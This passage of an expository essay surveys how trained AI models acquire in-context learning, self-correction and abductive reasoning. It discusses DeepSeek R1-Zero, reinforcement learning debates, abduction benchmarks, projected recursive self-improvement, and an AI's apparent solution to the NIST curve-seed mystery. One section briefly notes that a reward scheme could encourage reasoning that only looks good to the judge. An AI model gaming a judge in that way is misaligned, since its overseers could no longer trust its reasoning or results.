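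If METR is right, AI has made the process that improves AI about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.2). That would be second-order improvement on a scale that none of the search programs approached. It is not yet clear that the process is recursive, since a single doubling of speed could be a one-off gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would rule out further acceleration, but its measurements cover a short period and mostly concern tasks with clear right answers.

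All of this involved design, since Anthropic's researchers were deliberately trying to build better models. But nobody hand-coded the models' ability to find a fault in a program and suggest a fix. That ability came from training, as it did for the models that proposed changes in AlphaEvolve and the DGM.

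## Inference and self-correction acquired by neural networks in training

Training a language model usually involves two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Both stages optimize only for performance, but networks have learned through them to infer hidden facts and correct some of their own mistakes.

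### Learning from examples in the input

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". It infers the task without being told what it is and without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to a new task from examples in its input. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, not to learn from examples.

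Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had already explained why training on prediction could have this effect. Suppose a network has to predict sequences from many sources, without labels showing which source produced each one. It will predict better if it uses the start of each sequence to work out the likely source.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one of which lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. For each training sequence, somebody draws a coin and tosses it several times, and the network predicts each toss. Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictions:

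| Tosses so far | Chance that it is the 80 per cent coin | Chance that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 60% |
| heads | 67% | 67% |
| heads, heads | 80% | 72% |
| heads, heads, tails | 57% | 63% |
| heads, heads, tails, heads | 73% | 69% |

The network can reach these numbers without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it, because the training data follow the rule. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 come from each coin. Of these, 320 sequences from the first coin and 80 from the second begin with two heads. Of these 400 sequences, 288, or 72 per cent, continue with another head. The loss for each toss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual result. After two heads, a network that always predicts 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.624, and one that predicts 72 per cent has a loss of 0.593. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network toward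 the Bayesian answer.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or 67 per cent. Only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so the network didn't need to memorise a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. Its memory came to resemble a grid in which each position stood for one combination of heads and tails, so a head followed by a tail led to about the same position as a tail followed by a head. The researchers supplied the coins, the memory cells and the loss, but didn't program the network to count.

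*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on several prediction and gambling tasks. The two behaved alike, and their internal states corresponded closely enough that one could approximately simulate the other. This internal correspondence makes the result stronger evidence than the theorems about world models, which concern only an agent's behavior.

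### From coins to documents

Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to text. Each document has a hidden "concept" that shapes what comes next. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers what kind of document it is processing will predict the rest better, and it can use the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

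One difficulty is that prompts don't look like ordinary documents. Biographies, for example, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can still work if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away. Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and the format can reduce that ratio by at most a factor of two. Each example then favours the right concept by at least two to one, and ten examples together favour it by at least 1,024 to one.

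In-context learning emerged in networks trained on artificial documents with hidden concepts. This happened both in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in an older type called LSTMs. The hidden concepts were crucial to the result.

In both accounts, the network performs the hypothesis selection described in the first section. Its hypotheses are the sources in the training data, and the proofs assume that the true source is one of them. After a hundred heads in a row, a network trained on the two coins above would give the 80 per cent coin a probability of almost 1 and would never infer that the coin had heads on both sides.

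### Which training data produce the ability

A network can also lower its loss by storing answers in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that the training data determine whether in-weights or in-context learning develops. As *Contrast Matters* (2026) summarises the result, in-context learning emerges from "bursty" data, in which related items occur close together, much as an unusual surname may appear ten times in one news story and never in the next thousand. Without bursts, the network stores answers in its weights. It learns both ways if the data are bursty and a few items are very common while most are rare, as words are in natural language.

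The number of different training tasks matters too. In 2022, Louis Kirsch and colleagues made many tasks from a set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on very many could learn new tasks from examples.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a later experiment by Allan Raventós and colleagues that is especially relevant to abduction. Each task was to work out a linear rule from examples. Below a critical number of training tasks, the networks behaved as if they were choosing among the rules they had seen in training. Above it, they came close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a linear rule to data. As a simplified example, suppose a network is given "1 gives 2" and "2 gives 4". A network that has seen only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3" is limited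 to those rules, but one that has seen thousands of multipliers can find "multiply by 2" even if that rule was never in its training data.

The second network has produced a hypothesis that nobody listed, which is a modest kind of hypothesis generation. But the rule still belongs to a family the researchers chose. If the true rule were "multiply the number by itself", training only on linear rules would not prepare a network to find it.

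Researchers therefore need to distinguish two kinds of diversity, as *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out: the number of tasks of the same type, such as different linear rules, and the number of types. Mixing types can help a network learn faster. Networks trained on linear, quadratic and other functions together spent less time on the initial plateau, where performance hardly improves, than networks trained on one type alone.

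### Why the ability can fade

In-context learning can also disappear during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that first learn from context but, with enough further training, come to rely on knowledge stored in their weights instead. The loss keeps falling throughout training.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) explains the order mathematically for simple documents, each of which draws its words from one of D topics. With a vocabulary of K words, a specialised network has to learn K word frequencies for each topic, or D × K numbers. An in-context rule that estimates the frequencies from the document has about K² numbers, however many topics there are. For a 100-word vocabulary, the in-context rule has about 10,000 numbers, while the specialised solution needs 2,000 for 20 topics and 100,000 for 1,000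 topics. With enough topics, the network learns the in-context rule first. It later switches to the specialised solution, which predicts better once the network has seen enough data to learn it. The time between learning the rule and switching grows with the number of topics.

A network can find the general solution even when memorising its training tasks would give a lower loss. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains this by showing that a simplified version of the memorising solution is approximately the general one. A partly trained network has learned only the simplified version, so it generalises for a while before it memorises.

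These results come from small, artificial problems. Large language models train on far more varied text, which may be why they keep the ability. But an ability that arises as a by-product of training may not last. Hintze's self-replicating language models similarly lost factual knowledge that didn't help them reproduce.

### In-context learning in a model trained on DNA

Most language models learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining, giving examples and drawing conclusions. Models might therefore copy in-context learning from people. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA sequences.

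The researchers made 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, such as reversing it or changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. They wrote the digits as randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as randomly chosen numerals for Qwen3, a family of language models. They gave each model between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, then tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string.

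Both families improved steadily with each doubling of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40 per cent of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model got almost 35 per cent. Guessing the most common output in the examples did worse and didn't improve with more examples. Evo2 was nearly perfect when the output was always the same, but its accuracy fell to about 20 per cent when the output depended on all eight digits of the input.

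The experiment shows that human text isn't necessary for this ability. DNA is a product of undirected selection, so in this case no person designed the ability or the patterns in the data. People still supplied the network, the loss, the learning rule and trillions of letters of DNA in an orderly form. Evo2's higher scores don't show that it learns better than Qwen3. Long strings of a few repeated letters are normal in DNA but unusual in text, and Qwen3 could easily learn to copy a string when the layout was more familiar.

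The rules are also far from being explanations, because a model that works out "reverse the string" has found a pattern in its examples without proposing a cause.

### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Pretrained models can learn from text, but they are not necessarily good at detecting their own errors. The best-known evidence that training can produce self-correction comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it examples of good reasoning.

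The reward had two equally weighted parts. The model received one for a correct answer, which a program could check by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on code. It received the other for putting its reasoning between special markers before the answer, regardless of the reasoning's content.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared them with one another. The score of answer i was

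A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean)/(standard deviation),

where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose all 16 answers use the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the program learns nothing from them.

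Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

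The model learned from its own attempts, which DeepSeek calls "self-evolution". But it wasn't changing itself in the way self-improvement requires, because a training program written by people made every change to its weights. People also influenced the timing. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may have caused some of the late rise in the model's use of "wait".

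Nobody specified how DeepSeek's R1-Zero model should reason, and some of the results were unwelcome. It occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. When DeepSeek later rewarded another model for keeping to one language, that model's performance fell slightly.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained a great deal of written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to this base model and found that it already wrote phrases like "wait" and "verify the problem" fairly often, before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's answers weren't necessarily more accurate when they contained reflection. This doesn't show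 that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect more on problems that it is more likely to get wrong.

Researchers at Essential AI ran a more direct test in 2025. They planted errors in chains of reasoning and checked whether models could still reach the right answer. This ability appeared early in pretraining and grew as training continued. This shows that models can recover from errors without reinforcement learning, although the researchers, not the models, made the errors in this test.

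Also in 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues investigated why two base models of the same size, Qwen and Llama, responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more, and it already tended to check its results and back up after a dead end. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it caught up. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama apparently needed to learn the habits rather than correct solutions.

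DeepSeek also found that the starting model mattered. Its early attempts with two smaller models produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive. Imitation of other AI systems doesn't fully explain the later successes, though. DeepSeek also tried Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard version. Its pretraining may have included many human examples of checking and correcting, but not transcripts from reasoning models.

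### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reflection was already present, reinforcement learning may only make models use their existing abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

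Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 500 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

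Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models often did better with many, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also reports. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers could teach it new ways of reasoning.

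Another 2025 result, from Rulin Shao and colleagues, fits this view. One family of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the models must have been able to solve the problems already. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) attributes the effect to training on a narrow range of questions that the model was already very likely to answer correctly. When models were trained on a broad range of questions, random rewards made them worse.

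The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on an artificial language with rules for replacing one string of letters with another. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". The pretraining data applied only one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, and it received a reward if it used the right format and ended with that letter.

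The hard problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts. One valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a" by combining the two rules above. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first became better at single steps, then began combining them, and later reused the combinations it had found.

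The reward didn't require the shortcuts to be valid, but most of them were. This seems to be because the training method compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps common in failures. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate its successful attempts, produced many more invalid shortcuts.

The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. It learned valid shortcuts that it had rarely or never used before. One, which the training had neither demonstrated nor required, was to reduce "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" to X, since exactly one of two identical things can't be true. The model applied this correctly in seven of nine circuits.

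*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities inside a model and identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable effect early in reinforcement learning but a clear effect by the end. This suggests that the model may have gained new abilities, but a feature can begin to affect a model's reasoning without giving it a new ability.

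### How rare a success can be

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by improving their component steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises that chance to 90 per cent per step, the model will solve the whole problem about 12 per cent of the time. One could say that training only raised the odds of a solution that was already possible, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

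Reinforcement learning does still need some successes to work with. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many. In their puzzles, a key normally opens a chest 80 per cent of the time. In 5 per cent of cases, however, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A player whose key fails has to decide whether it was bad luck or a changed lock, which is a small case of hypothesis selection. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

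π(k) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2<sup>k</sup>),

or 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two.

The researchers pretrained small language models on nine million games by a scripted player who switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, switching 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Since they were imitating a player who already followed Bayes' rule, this isn't evidence that they discovered the rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for escaping from the room, after which they switched 10 per cent of the time after one failure and 77 per cent after two. This was closer to the best strategy, which is to try the key again after one failure and switch after two.

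But when the pretraining games showed a timely switch in no more than one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the models became even less likely to try it. Near this threshold, most runs learned either all nine rules in the test or none. Those that succeeded had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. One applied this habit to a rule for which it had never tried the other tool during reinforcement learning.

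Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict these outcomes fairly well from how many groups of attempts they expected to include a successful use of the new action. The training program compares attempts in groups, as DeepSeek's did, and a run can learn the action only from groups that include such a success. A run had an even chance of learning it with about 35 such groups expected, a one-in-ten chance with about 10, and a nine-in-ten chance with about 80.

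For example, suppose a run has 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, and the base model succeeds with the new action once in 1,000 attempts. Each group has a 1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>, or 1.6 per cent, chance of containing a success, so about 100 groups will contain one, and the model will probably learn the action. If the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 10 groups will contain a success, and the run will probably fail. More training can make up for a low initial success rate. In a setting where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when the researchers increased the training four- or eightfold.

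Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning "creates" an ability depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more common. If it has only the separate skills, training has to combine them. If it lacks those skills, it first needs to acquire them some other way. The reward matters too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that models can learn behaviour they almost never showed before if the reward is accurate and detailed enough to guide them along the way.

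Digital organisms in Avida faced much the same problem, since they evolved the EQU function only when simpler functions were also rewarded. Pretraining gives language models a huge supply of such stepping stones, most of them from human writing. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. The data had to include several simplifying steps in a row, and the same number of scattered steps helped much less.

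### Correction with and without outside feedback

During training, R1-Zero depended on feedback from a program that checked its answers. It gets no such feedback when it solves a new problem, so any mistake it catches then is an example of intrinsic self-correction. Reinforcement learning with an answer key can therefore produce a model that corrects some of its errors without outside feedback.

Simply asking a model to review its answer is much less reliable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes such methods as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well.

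A simple calculation shows why outside feedback matters so much. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When it reviews its answers, it fixes 20 per cent of the wrong ones but spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. If it reviews everything, it fixes six answers and spoils seven, leaving 69 right. If a test first identifies the 30 wrong answers, the model reviews only those and ends with 76 right. It fixes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but with the test it doesn't have to find them. At the same rates, a better model would lose more by reviewing everything. If it started with 90 right answers, it would end with 83.

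How well a model can correct itself also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that researchers should study where intrinsic self-correction works, for example on tasks with explicit constraints that a model can check, instead of asking whether it works in general. A model can count the lines of a poem that should have fourteen, but a date it misremembers is harder to check because the same faulty memory produces both the answer and the check.

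*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) challenges the idea that small language models can correct themselves without outside help. It gives the models, including some trained for reasoning, access to an oracle, a source of reliable help. It argues that a model that can't correct itself even then has no chance of doing so alone.

Larger reasoning models also miss mistakes they should be able to catch. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, solved 79.8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on an average attempt, but solved 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. In roughly one attempt in ten, it failed on a problem it could solve.

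## How well trained models reason abductively, and the claim that they cannot

Trained networks can choose between hypotheses in small, artificial problems. Whether they can reason abductively in general is more controversial. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that abduction is beyond the kinds of computing they knew of. Their arguments are good reasons to look carefully at what high scores on abduction tests mean.

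### Fodor's argument from relevance

Fodor's target in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) was the theory that all thinking is classical computation, in which a machine manipulates symbols purely according to their form. He argued roughly as follows:

> Classical computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it handles.
> How good an explanation is depends on global properties, such as how well it fits with everything else the thinker believes.
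> So classical computation can't account for abduction.

One of Fodor's examples is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the thought has the same form in both cases. A belief's form doesn't show what it will be relevant to, and almost any fact could turn out to matter, as when the baker with the flat loaf needed to think about who had filled a jar.

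A program could avoid missing anything by considering every combination of its beliefs, but this would be hopelessly slow because just 100 beliefs have more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The program could instead use rules of thumb to pick out the relevant beliefs. Fodor replied that choosing a suitable rule of thumb already requires knowing what is relevant.

This regress ends if the system doesn't have to choose its rules of thumb by reasoning. Natural selection or training can leave it with habits of attention that worked in the past, like the pecking instinct of Peirce's chick. A system with such habits will sometimes miss what matters, as people do. Fodor's argument shows at most that perfect abduction is infeasible, for brains as well as computers.

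The premise about local properties also describes modern neural networks poorly. When a transformer processes a token, it can draw on every earlier token in its input, and how much each one counts depends on the rest of the text. For 1,000 tokens, that means only about 500,000 pairs. Fodor rejected neural networks as well, partly because he thought they couldn't let the same belief be central to one theory and marginal to another. A transformer reweighs its input each time, which seems to answer this objection, but only experiments can show whether it will use the relevant fact.

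### Larson's argument from three kinds of inference

Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) relies on the distinction between deduction, induction and abduction:

> General intelligence requires deduction, induction and abduction, and abduction can't be reduced to the other two. Hand-written rules give computers deduction, and learning from data gives them induction. Nobody knows how to program abduction, so present methods don't lead to general intelligence.

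Larson's argument is about the methods people had in 2021, and he allowed that somebody might discover a better one. It does not show that trained or evolved systems cannot reason abductively. That would follow only if a system could have only the abilities that somebody knows how to program, which is false. Nobody wrote the routine that Avida's trail followers use to learn what a sign means, and human beings reasoned abductively long before there were any programmers.

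Larson's claim that learning from data yields only induction is harder to dismiss, but he seems to confuse how a system is produced with what it then does. Training fits weights to examples, which is induction in a broad sense, but the resulting network can perform any computation that lowers the loss. A network trained on thousands of sums might learn a method of adding, which isn't induction. Similarly, the networks that learned to predict coin tosses ended up weighing hypotheses about which coin produced the tosses.

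The argument is stronger against hypothesis generation. If a model can only recombine what it has read, it should fail when the right explanation is of a kind that nobody has written about. Researchers can test that prediction, but most tests of abduction don't check it.

### What abduction tests ask a model to do

Peirce described abduction as both forming a hypothesis and choosing one. Most scholars now think he mainly meant forming hypotheses, as Salimi and colleagues explain in their survey. The modern idea of "inference to the best explanation", which the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965, is mostly about choosing between them.

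AI researchers also use "abductive reasoning" in more than one sense. In some tests of it, a model chooses the more plausible of two explanations for an everyday event. In others, it judges a single explanation, writes one in its own words, supplies a missing fact or writes a program that accounts for some data.

After reviewing more than 60 papers, Salimi and colleagues also criticize the tests for covering few fields and having a shallow structure. Most pose a single question with fixed evidence, whereas a doctor or detective can look for more. They warn that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is actually inferring an explanation.

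### Syllogisms in reverse

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest published scores. Its test reverses a standard form of deduction. In the deductive version, "all things that were in the bag are white" and "these balls were in the bag" together imply that the balls are white. In the abductive version, the model is given the rule and told that the balls are white, and must pick the best explanation from three options: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation.

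The researchers wrote 216 such problems and 216 matching deductive ones. They tested each model without examples and then with eight solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 34 | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 72 | 29 | 96 |
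| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 38 | 44 | 29 | 50 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 37 | 53 | 75 | 85 |

Every model did worse at abduction than at deduction. The correct answer to half of the abduction problems was "neither", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 50 per cent and beaten all but one of the abduction results. When GPT-4 was given no examples, it didn't choose "neither" for any of the 108 problems where that was the correct answer.

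GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it confused what follows from a fact with what explains it. Suppose the rule is "all waterproof things are sold at the shop" and the observation is "these shoes are waterproof". It follows that the shop sells the shoes, but that doesn't explain why they are waterproof. On every problem of this form, GPT-4 chose the statement that followed.

However, these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning first. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, which can reason at length before they answer. The test also requires models only to select an explanation, since whenever there is a good one, it is among the options. Abe and colleagues still regard the task as a simple form of generation, because the wrong options aren't possible explanations at all.

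They also found that common sense biased GPT-4's answers. Without examples, it got 47 per cent right when the rule agreed with common sense but only 35 per cent when it didn't, as in "all things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Letting common sense interfere is a fault in a logic exercise, but a reasoner that ignored everything else it knew would do badly at real abduction, as Fodor stressed.

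### Training models on abductive tasks

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, asked whether training could improve abduction in general and not just the score on one test. They applied reinforcement learning to four small open models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. As in R1-Zero's training, the method compares several answers to the same question.

The training tasks covered both parts of abduction. For hypothesis selection, the models chose the likelier cause of an event or judged whether evidence supported a claim. For hypothesis generation, they supplied a missing fact or wrote a program that captured the hidden rule behind pairs of inputs and outputs. The reward for each answer was

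R = (r<sub>cor</sub> + r<sub>cov</sub> + r<sub>dir</sub>)/3.

Here r<sub>cor</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r<sub>cov</sub> is the share of the observed details that the model's reasoning takes into account. The last term, r<sub>dir</sub>, is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it is mixed. A larger language model scored coverage and direction.

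This formula can score a wrong answer with good reasoning above a right answer with poor reasoning. A right answer earns 0.33 if its reasoning ignores the evidence and runs in the wrong direction, while a wrong answer earns 0.67 if its reasoning covers all the evidence and runs in the right direction. That makes sense if good reasoning habits carry over to other problems, but it also encourages reasoning that only looks good to the judge.

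The researchers then tested the models on 11 tasks they hadn't trained on. Every model improved on every task, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Rewarding correct answers alone accounted for 4.7 of these points, and the other two terms added 2.7. The largest gain was 30.8 points, for a model naming the killer in written murder mysteries.

Four of the 11 tasks were controls that don't call for abduction, such as predicting an effect from its cause. The models improved on these too, so at least part of the gain probably came from better general reasoning. Most of the other seven tasks test selecting an explanation. Only two clearly require the model to produce one. In one of these, the model supplies a missing fact in a logic puzzle, and in the other it finds and repairs faults in machine-learning code.

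Some selection tasks also have shortcuts. In an example from ART, a widely used test, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. The model has to decide whether he made a wish with a penny or on a shooting star. A model could get this right by association, without reasoning about explanations, because fountains, pennies and wishes often occur together in text.

The team also examined one model's written reasoning. The share of the evidence it discussed rose from 33 to 53 per cent. It also considered more alternatives and ruled out more rivals, although the researchers hadn't rewarded it for either. This suggests that the training taught more than a trick for earning the reward, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

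So training can strengthen an ability to select explanations, and the improvement transfers to new tasks. But these researchers rewarded abduction directly, using their own definition of it, so the experiment doesn't show that abduction would arise without anyone aiming for it.

### A world that requires a new idea

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world that tests hypothesis generation much more directly. An AI agent explores five connected workplaces, where it can read instruments and maintain various objects. It first learns the theory that every object is separate and works at its own rate, which is exactly right for the first few objects.

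It fails elsewhere because some objects belong to a single hidden unit and take turns acting. If three supermarket tills share one cashier, someone who watches only one till sees it working a third of the time and may conclude that it is slow. In the simulated world, scheduled maintenance regularly merges 36 objects into nine units. Each unit can act through only one object at a time, so most of the objects become inactive. The agent has to explain this stall, then predict three instrument readings after a change it hasn't seen before.

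Each workplace suggests a different wrong explanation, such as limited capacity or a shared power supply. The correct explanation in all five workplaces is the hidden units. Neither the instruments nor the instructions mention them, so the agent has to think of them itself.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 200 actions per run. In the versions of the world that hid the units, the models' notes rejected the original theory in 46 per cent of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden units as an explanation.

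Another result complicates what looks like strong support for Larson. In some runs, the researchers gave the agents a document that described the hidden units and most of the rules they follow. If generating the hypothesis had been the only difficulty, these agents should have succeeded. When the evidence remained scattered, they ran about three times as many experiments but established only about one more of the 18 findings the researchers had defined. None of them predicted all three readings. In a separate check, a model failed to make the prediction even with all the necessary readings in a single prompt. The models evidently also had trouble combining evidence from different places.

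The methods that the researchers added to help the agents include one that imitates evolution. It keeps a population of possible mechanisms, mutates them and retains those that best fit what has already happened. Across five models, it added an average of 0.18 findings out of 18 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.50), so it may have had no effect. Having the model periodically criticise its own account did about as well and used much less computation.

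A likely reason is that selecting the best-fitting mechanism helps only if some candidate contains the right idea. If every candidate treats the objects as separate, the search can only find the best of the wrong explanations. These explanations also fit their own workplaces quite well, so a half-formed idea about hidden units might bring no advantage at first, as with EQU in Avida.

Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, established 7.6 and 7.1 findings per run in their makers' own coding software, compared with 3.5 for the 11 other models in the same test worlds. Fable 5.1 redescribed the world in suitable new variables in five of its eight runs without the document, which none of the 11 other models had done. Neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra proposed the hidden units without help. In a longer run of 600 actions, with the document and with related evidence placed side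 by side, Fable 5.1 predicted all three readings correctly.

These results come from one invented world, and Li and colleagues haven't tested human volunteers in it, who might fail too. The test is still valuable because its answer could not have been in the models' training data. It also separates rejecting a theory from inventing its replacement, and the models were much better at rejecting.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

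Benchmarks use problems whose answers someone already knows, but in October 2026 an AI model explained something that had puzzled cryptographers for more than 25 years.

Websites and software rely on digital signatures to prove where data came from, and many of these signatures use a few standard equations called elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST published the curves in 2000. Each curve depends on a number made by scrambling a "seed", and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where it got them. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve that it secretly knew how to break.

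The best-known innocent explanation for the ECDSA curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that the seeds came from a joke message like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried many such phrases without success, but this hardly counted against his explanation, because there were always more phrases to try.

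*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The steps described in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) fit the two parts of abduction well.

Claude first hypothesized that the seeds came from one of the ordinary random-number generators programmers used in the 1990s. Such a generator repeatedly applies a simple formula to a stored number, so its outputs look random but follow from its starting value. Claude then wrote a program to check the seeds for signs of these generators.

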